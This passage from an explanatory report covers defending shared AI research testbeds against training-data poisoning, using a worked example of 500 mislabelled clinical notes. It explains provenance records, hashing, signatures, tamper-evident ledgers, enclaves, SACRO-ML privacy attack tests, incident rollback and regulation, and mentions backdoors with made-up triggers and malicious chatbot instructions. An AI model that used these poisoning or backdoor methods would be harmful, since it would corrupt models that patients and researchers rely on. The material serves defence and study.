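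MITRE has mainly responded by updating ATLAS faster and asking more organisations to help. It published 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with one gap of seven months. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has since switched to monthly releases. MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, and has produced its first "rapid response report" on an emerging incident.

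Faster publication reduces accuracy somewhat. In the July 2026 file, the entry on guardrails for generative AI refers readers to a mitigation about logging but gives the number of a different one. A human reader will probably notice the mistake, but a program that looks up mitigations by number may retrieve the wrong one.

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for the new contributions, including banks, security companies, Microsoft and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, but no universities or public research computing centres. These organisations helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with an emphasis on language models and agents. Those are currently the biggest concern for businesses, but this emphasis may leave attacks between research groups underrepresented.

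MITRE's new work on threat emulation has the same emphasis. The project is developing code that defenders can use to imitate attacks on their own systems, and its first scenarios involve malicious instructions to company chatbots. An operator who wants to rehearse poisoning a shared dataset still has to build most of the test.

### Reports, frequencies and a sharing centre

Operators cannot use these changes to work out how often attacks happen. A case study depends on somebody discovering an attack and being willing to describe it, and MITRE selects cases that illustrate techniques. The two poisoning incidents among the first 16 case studies therefore do not mean that one attack in eight is a poisoning attack. If the number of case studies doubled, the cause could equally be more attacks, more reporting or more work by MITRE's editors.

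The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which organisations could share information about AI attacks in confidence. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have similar centres. A member can warn others about a malicious file without publicly admitting that it was deceived, which removes one reason for staying silent.

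A centre of this kind could issue warnings with only a few reports, but to estimate how often attacks occur, it would need members to report at regular intervals even if nothing had happened. It would then know how many testbeds had been monitored and for how long. For example, if 50 testbeds reported for two years and confirmed four poisoning attacks in total, the rate would be four per 100 testbed-years. With so few attacks, the true rate of confirmed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten per 100 testbed-years, and this would still exclude attacks that nobody detected.

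## Controls a testbed operator can apply and what surveys show about their use

A warning from a sharing centre helps an operator only if the testbed's records show who imported the malicious file and which models trained on it. The operator has to set up those records, and the controls that protect them, before an attack. Suppose a cardiology group in the example testbed contributes its 50,000 notes, and 500 come from the website in the rare-drug attack. The groups later fine-tune a downloaded language model on the common dataset and release the result. The operator can apply different controls to the notes and the model at each stage.

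### Quarantine, source records and hashes at entry

New files should first go into quarantine, a storage area that ordinary training jobs cannot read. The operator can then scan them for hidden code, run filters and have somebody read a sample. The sample matters because filters miss some poison, and sampling works much better when files have source records. A reviewer who reads 100 of the group's 50,000 notes at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 500 poisoned ones, but will see only one on average. A single "routine" label on a note about a rare drug looks like an ordinary mistake. If every note has a source record, the reviewer can instead read 100 notes from the new website, and will find that they all concern the same drug and carry the same label.

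A useful source record shows where a note came from, who obtained it and when, who labelled it, and any changes made to it. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, treats missing or altered records of this kind as a security risk in themselves. It recommends checking that the records are complete and consistent before training starts.

The operator also calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that depends on every character in it. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one letter changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. For the downloaded language model, the operator compares the hash with the one its developer published. The operator should get the published hash from a different place than the model, because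 an attacker who controls a download page can replace both.

The NSA and its partners also advise organisations to require suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. Suppliers can certify only what they know, so certification is useful mainly for establishing who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### What a hash or signature proves

A digital signature links a file's hash to the signer's identity. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

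Suppose the website's owner writes the 500 mislabelled notes on Monday. On Tuesday, the cardiology group downloads them, records the file's hash and signs it. On Friday, a training job recalculates the hash and it matches. The match proves that the file hasn't changed since Tuesday, and the signature proves that somebody with the group's key approved it. Both checks pass despite the attack because the owner mislabelled the notes before the group recorded the hash and signed it.

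| What happens to the 500 notes | Hash recorded at entry | Group's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The website's owner mislabels them before the download | Matches | Valid |
| A fellow tenant edits the stored file | Does not match | Invalid |
| An administrator edits the file and replaces the recorded hash | Matches | Invalid, unless the administrator has the group's key |
| A dishonest group member edits the file, records a new hash and signs again | Matches for the new version | Valid, and shows whose key signed it |

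Signed models have the same weakness. The NSA and its partners acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how they edited it. These records help show that a file is authentic, but not that its content is true.

### Versions, write rights and approval in storage

After review, the notes become part of a new version of the common dataset, say version 14. Nobody can edit version 14, so any correction produces version 15. At 2 kilobytes per note, the whole dataset is about 2 gigabytes, so 100 complete versions would fit on one ordinary disk. An operator with hundreds of terabytes of images would have to store the differences between versions instead of complete copies.

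Read-only versions work only if the operator separates write permissions. Contributors should be able to add files to quarantine but not to the approved dataset, and training jobs should be able to read the approved dataset but not change it. Anyone who wanted to scramble stored data, as allegedly happened at ByteDance, would then need an account that could publish new versions.

With two-person approval, one such account is not enough to release a new version. A member of the contributing group proposes the version, and someone outside the group must approve it. This stops one dishonest member or a thief with one password, but not two people who conspire or two honest people who both overlook the poisoning. The rule should also cover deletions. A testbed whose only administrator is a graduate student could ask a partner university to provide the second approver.

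Records of these decisions need protection from the people who make them. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, in which each person signs their own revisions. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. If eₖ is entry k and H is the hash function, the ledger stores

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ).

An administrator who alters entry 12 changes h₁₂ and therefore every later value. The administrator could recalculate all of them, so a second institution should save its own copy of the latest value, for example once a day. Any rewritten history would then not match that copy.

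An append-only ledger conflicts with the need to delete some data, for instance when a patient withdraws consent. The operator can keep the records outside the ledger and enter only their hashes, so deleting a record leaves the history intact. But an attacker can recover a short record from its hash by hashing every possible value, and a six-digit patient number has only a million. The operator should therefore combine each short record with a secret random value before hashing it.

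### Isolation and logging during training

The fine-tuning job should run under its own account that can read one version of the dataset and write only to its own output folder. It should hold only the passwords and access keys it needs. Programs that preview or test uploaded files need even stricter isolation, because both Wiz's researchers and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through such programs. The operator can also avoid sharing GPUs between groups if those GPUs are vulnerable to known memory attacks.

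The NSA and its partners recommend a "zero trust" design, in which the system checks every access request, even those from inside the network. The hijacked Ray clusters did not check requests this way.

Strong separation is possible on very large shared machines. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) describes rules and technology that let researchers use health records and other protected data on the Summit supercomputer, with plans to extend this to its successor, Frontier. According to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Lab and Veterans Affairs Use Summit Supercomputer Security Framework* (2022), researchers working with veterans' health records opened a secure tunnel from a protected data system to Summit, where they looked for correlations among millions of variables. Few hospitals or universities could afford a separate supercomputer for such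 a project.

For every job, the testbed should log who started it, the training settings, the random seed, and the hashes of the dataset, base model, code, software libraries and finished model. Checking the library hashes at the start of each job could catch changes like the one to PyTorch at ByteDance. The testbed should send the logs to a separate machine where the cluster's administrators cannot edit them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) similarly combines access controls and tamper-proof logging with programmes to detect insider threats, although it is about the companies that build the most advanced models.

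The NSA and its partners advise organisations to verify the training database's certificate at the start of each run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. In a testbed, one expired certificate could therefore stop twenty groups. The operator could reduce the disruption by letting groups continue on an older version of the database with a valid signature while staff investigate.

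### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects notes on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an administrator may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and block access by the rest of the machine and by its administrators.

A hospital that wants to share its notes with the testbed also needs to know which program will receive them, and it can check this through remote attestation. The processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hospital compares this hash with that of the training program it approved, and sends the decryption key for its notes only if the two match.

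The hospital still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the approved program, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. Confidential computing also doesn't protect against poisoned notes, because the approved program will learn from them like any others. It can make poisoned notes harder to find, because the operator can no longer read the notes. To screen them out, the groups would have to agree on a filter and run it inside the protected program.

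(Engineers often call the protected area of a processor a secure enclave. This is different from a secure data enclave, the closed research environment described at the beginning, though an operator can use both together.)

### Five Safes and the NAIRR design

Secure data enclaves mainly protect records from misuse by the researchers who analyse them. Many follow a framework called the Five Safes. Under it, a committee in the example testbed would first decide whether sorting clinical notes is an acceptable use of patient records (safe projects). The researchers would complete training and sign an agreement (safe people), and work only on a monitored platform (safe settings). The operator would remove names and other identifying details from the notes (safe data) and check every table, chart or model before it leaves the platform (safe outputs).

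These layers are meant to prevent disclosure and help less against poisoning. An approved researcher on an approved project can still mislabel notes, and the output check screens for patient information, not backdoors. But the framework makes an attacker easier to identify, since it excludes anonymous users and requires monitoring.

The NAIRR Task Force combined the Five Safes with NIST's security standards in its 2023 plan. The plan proposed two zones, each with its own uniform security rules. The open zone would prioritise easy access through a single login and would suit classroom use. A specialised provider would run and monitor the secure zone and ensure that its enclaves complied with laws on health and government data. Every user would need annual training in privacy and civil rights. The task force also wanted a safe and confidential way to report concerns about research integrity,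 which might help a student who suspects a colleague of sabotage.

Much of this is still planned. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes the secure part as a pilot that assembles example enclaves and privacy tools and develops requirements for a future system. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals that led to the new operations centre, makes the centre responsible for setting security requirements for users, partners and resources, while emphasising openness and transparency. The centre must also help decide which datasets qualify and include access controls in a new web portal within a year of the award. NSF announced the centre only in September 2026, so its security requirements are probably still in preparation, and they will also depend on the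 partner organisations that run the computers.

Individual universities already apply strict rules to some data. The *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* from Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside, forbids researchers to download controlled genomic data to a laptop, office computer or ordinary campus server. The data must go directly from the agency that supplies it into the enclave. This rule mainly protects privacy, but it also removes several places where someone could alter the files on the way.

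### Signing and safe formats at release

When the note-sorting model is ready, the operator should store its weights in a format that cannot run code, such as SafeTensors. If a group has saved the model as a pickle file, converting it requires opening the file, which can run code, so the conversion should take place on an isolated machine. Some models also need their own Python code, which the operator has to review separately because a safe weight format does not protect against it.

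The operator then signs a list of every file in the release with its hash, along with the dataset version and the name of the base model. A hospital that downloads the model can check its files against the list, and can find out later whether the testbed has withdrawn a dataset or base model used to build it. The signing key should be on a separate device that takes two people to use. Otherwise, an intruder with operator rights could sign an altered model.

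### SACRO's disclosure checks

Models are much harder to check for disclosure than tables. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that trusted research environments, the usual British term for secure data enclaves, lacked mature processes and tools for checking models. They relied on some manual checking, which was probably inadequate because a person can look at a model's parameters and not notice what they reveal.

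The British SACRO project develops tools for such checks. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) covers tables, charts and statistical models. Automatic rules that examine one table at a time can miss disclosure through subtraction. If one table covers 40 patients and another covers the same group without one person, the difference describes that person. So the toolkit is meant to assist human checkers, not replace them.

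*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a free package of checks to run before and after training a machine-learning model. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree, for instance, sorts records into small groups by applying a series of tests. By default, a group can contain a single training record, and the model's output may then directly reveal one patient's outcome. The enclave's staff set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit. SACRO-ML also detects if someone changes a setting after training to make a model look safer than it is.

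After training, the package runs attacks on the model to test it. One is LiRA, the membership inference attack described earlier. Another collects the model's outputs for records that were in the training data and records that were not, then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart. A real attacker would not know which records belong in which group, so this test should give a pessimistic estimate. Smith and colleagues included it because an enclave cannot control which new attacks people will try on a model after its release.

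A third test removes one attribute from a record, such as a patient's smoking status, and tries every possible value. If one value makes the model clearly most confident, the attack guesses that value, and otherwise it gives no answer. The result for attribute a is the ratio

ARR(a) = (share of training records guessed correctly) / (share of test records guessed correctly).

If the attack correctly guesses smoking status for 12% of training records and 8% of test records, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the model reveals no more about its training patients than about anyone else. A useful model may allow some correct guesses about everybody because smoking is related to disease. SACRO-ML does not count this as a leak.

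The package produces a report for the staff who decide on the release. It can use saved predictions to test models from other software, so it could test the note-sorting model. However, the version that Smith and colleagues describe tests for membership and missing attributes, not for the recovery of whole passages, so for a language model the operator should add the extraction test with made-up patient numbers described earlier. Tests based on a model's answers may also miss the data traps that Feng and Tramèr hid in a model's weights. Smith and colleagues explain how their tests work but do not measure how many unsafe models the tests catch.

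### Tracing, rollback and retraining after an incident

Suppose that three months later a doctor notices that the model labels every note about the rare drug "routine". The operator uses the source records to trace the problem to the website, and finds in the ledger that the site's 500 notes entered the common dataset in version 14. According to the job logs, groups trained nine models on versions 14 to 17, the current version. They fine-tuned four more from those nine, and trained another three on artificial notes generated by one of the nine. The operator therefore has to examine 16 models, although only nine were trained directly on the dataset containing the poisoned notes.

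The operator should withdraw these models from the registry, stop any jobs that use them, and quarantine a copy of the poisoned notes as evidence. Groups can temporarily return to version 13, which doesn't contain the website's notes but also lacks the cardiology group's other 49,500 notes and all later corrections. A better long-term solution is to build version 18 from version 17, leaving out the website's notes and any artificial notes that the affected models wrote.

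The groups should then retrain the affected models. If each of the 16 models takes 10 GPU-hours to fine-tune, this would take 160 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on an eight-GPU machine. Recovery would take far more work if the poison were in the pretrained model, because each group would need a different base model and might have to repeat months of experiments. After retraining, the operator should test the new models on fresh notes about the drug, since other sources might contain the same poison.

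The operator cannot recall copies that have left the testbed, but it can publish the hashes of withdrawn models so that users can recognise them. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so a hospital that has fine-tuned its copy will need its own record of which model it started from.

Recovery is harder if the attacker had operator rights. The operator then has to replace passwords and signing keys, and cannot rely on signatures or logs from after the first possible break-in. This makes copies held elsewhere very valuable, especially for unpublished clinical notes, which a group cannot download again from a public source as the LlamaGen team did. The operator should keep logs and old versions of the data for at least as long as anyone uses models trained on that data, because it may discover an attack late.

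### The NSA's guidance and the EU AI Act

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not legally binding and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It does not list research testbeds among them, but most of its advice suits testbeds too.

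The guidance has ten general practices:

- use reliable sources and track provenance
- verify data with hashes in storage and transit
- sign each approved revision
- use trusted infrastructure
- classify data and control access
- encrypt data
- store it on certified devices
- use privacy-preserving techniques
- delete data securely
- reassess the risks regularly

It also recommends the hash checks for web downloads described earlier. For material without an original hash, organisations could accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. The agencies advise against using web-crawled datasets if an organisation lacks the resources to examine them. They admit that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering such data.

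Two recommendations fit the experimental evidence less well. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poison. Genuine notes about the rare drug would help against that attack, but the later results of Souly and colleagues suggest that clean data does little against a backdoor with a made-up trigger. The second is a rule of thumb that treats a sudden, large drop in performance as a sign of poisoning rather than of ordinary changes in the data over time. It would miss both the rare-drug attack and a backdoor that has not been triggered.

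Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data and model poisoning. The article does not prescribe specific techniques such as hashing or differential privacy.

Most work in a testbed falls outside the Act. Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This changes if a hospital starts using the note-sorting model on patients. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the model could well fall under Article 15(5) once the high-risk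 rules apply. Its supplier would then need to account for training data that a research group may have collected years earlier, which is a good reason to keep source records from the start.

### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys suggest that many people who build AI systems have been unprepared for these attacks, though the samples are small and mostly from industry. The often-cited *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The study predates today's chatbots and most of the tools described here, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

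*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later studies. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because making the system work took priority. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of exposure to the attacks and related tools was a major obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at smaller companies often did not clearly distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems. In a testbed, someone who confuses the two could assume that a password and a virus scanner also protect the training data.

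Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own survey of 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. The sample therefore seems to date from around 2023, although the paper appeared in 2026. Participants with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions). A background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern (p = 0.101 and 0.056).

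This is weak evidence, since one changed answer could alter the result. The researchers made six such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Only the link with education in privacy, with a p-value of 0.001, would remain significant. People who choose to attend a security conference are also likely to be unusually interested in security. Concern and experience may be only loosely related. Of eight participants with experience of neural networks, seven had used the type common in image recognition, but only four saw potential security problems in it. Only one had used generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial data, but four saw potential problems in them.

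For secure enclaves, the 2021 finding about immature processes is more directly relevant. Smith and colleagues cite Kavianpour and colleagues' 2022 interview study of British enclaves, which likewise found too little understanding and too few tools for checking machine-learning models. SACRO-ML was a response to this shortage, so the situation may have improved.

None of these figures shows the share of testbeds that hash their data, require two approvals or could trace a poisoned record to every affected model. Survey researchers could ask for evidence of such controls, such as the date operators last restored an earlier dataset, which would be more informative than asking whether operators feel prepared.

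### Openness, cost and delay

Researchers have good reasons to object to strict controls. Smith and colleagues point out that if a model cannot leave an enclave, other scientists cannot reproduce the results that depend on it. According to Columbia University, projects in the NAIRR pilot must produce open, publishable results and make their products public as far as possible. A group that trains a model on protected patient notes may struggle to meet this requirement while also following strict controls.

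Closed data also limits what researchers can study. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports an estimate from a session at a NAIRR meeting that open and non-open datasets differ in size by a factor of 10,000 to a million. OpenMined has an interest in emphasising the problem because it offers software for analysing data without moving it, but hospitals undoubtedly hold far more clinical text than they publish.

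Procedures take time as well. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers to contact a university office before they request such data, receive it, store it in a new computing environment or give a collaborator access. Moving one project to a testbed could easily involve several of these steps. NAIRR pilot projects should finish within 12 months, so a month's wait for approval would use 8% of that time. A researcher pressed for time may be tempted to copy data to an unapproved machine, which would leave the testbed less secure than a quicker procedure would.

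Operators can reply that some controls save time. SACRO-ML warns about a risky setting before a group spends days training a model that the enclave would refuse to release. Its automatic reports also let staff concentrate on difficult cases. Operators can also point to separate zones, because a student who works with public data in NAIRR's open zone would not need safeguards designed for patient records. The NAIRR Task Force proposed similar flexibility for computing time. Staff would decide on small requests, worth about $1,000, in less than two weeks, while larger projects would go through peer review.

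Security measures designed for the most valuable commercial models would be excessive for most testbeds. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could protect finished models from the most capable foreign governments, using strict partitions and one-way data links. Network connections and physical access are limited, and the software is fixed, so researchers who install new software every week would find it very hard to work there. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

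Banerjee and Aarne would also exempt smaller research projects from the requirements they propose for the most advanced models, because they think such projects pose little risk to public safety and national security. In a testbed, though, computing budget is a poor guide to risk. The note-sorting model might cost very little to train and still delay urgent treatment if a hospital relied on it. An operator should consider what happens if a model is wrong and how many groups depend on the same data.

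In the example testbed, the operator can automate hashes, read-only versions, separate write rights and job logs, so it could reasonably require them for every project. Two-person approval and disclosure checks take people's time. They are worth the delay for the common dataset, for base models that many groups share and for any model that was trained on patient notes and will leave the testbed, but a group testing an idea on public data for an afternoon should not have to wait for them.
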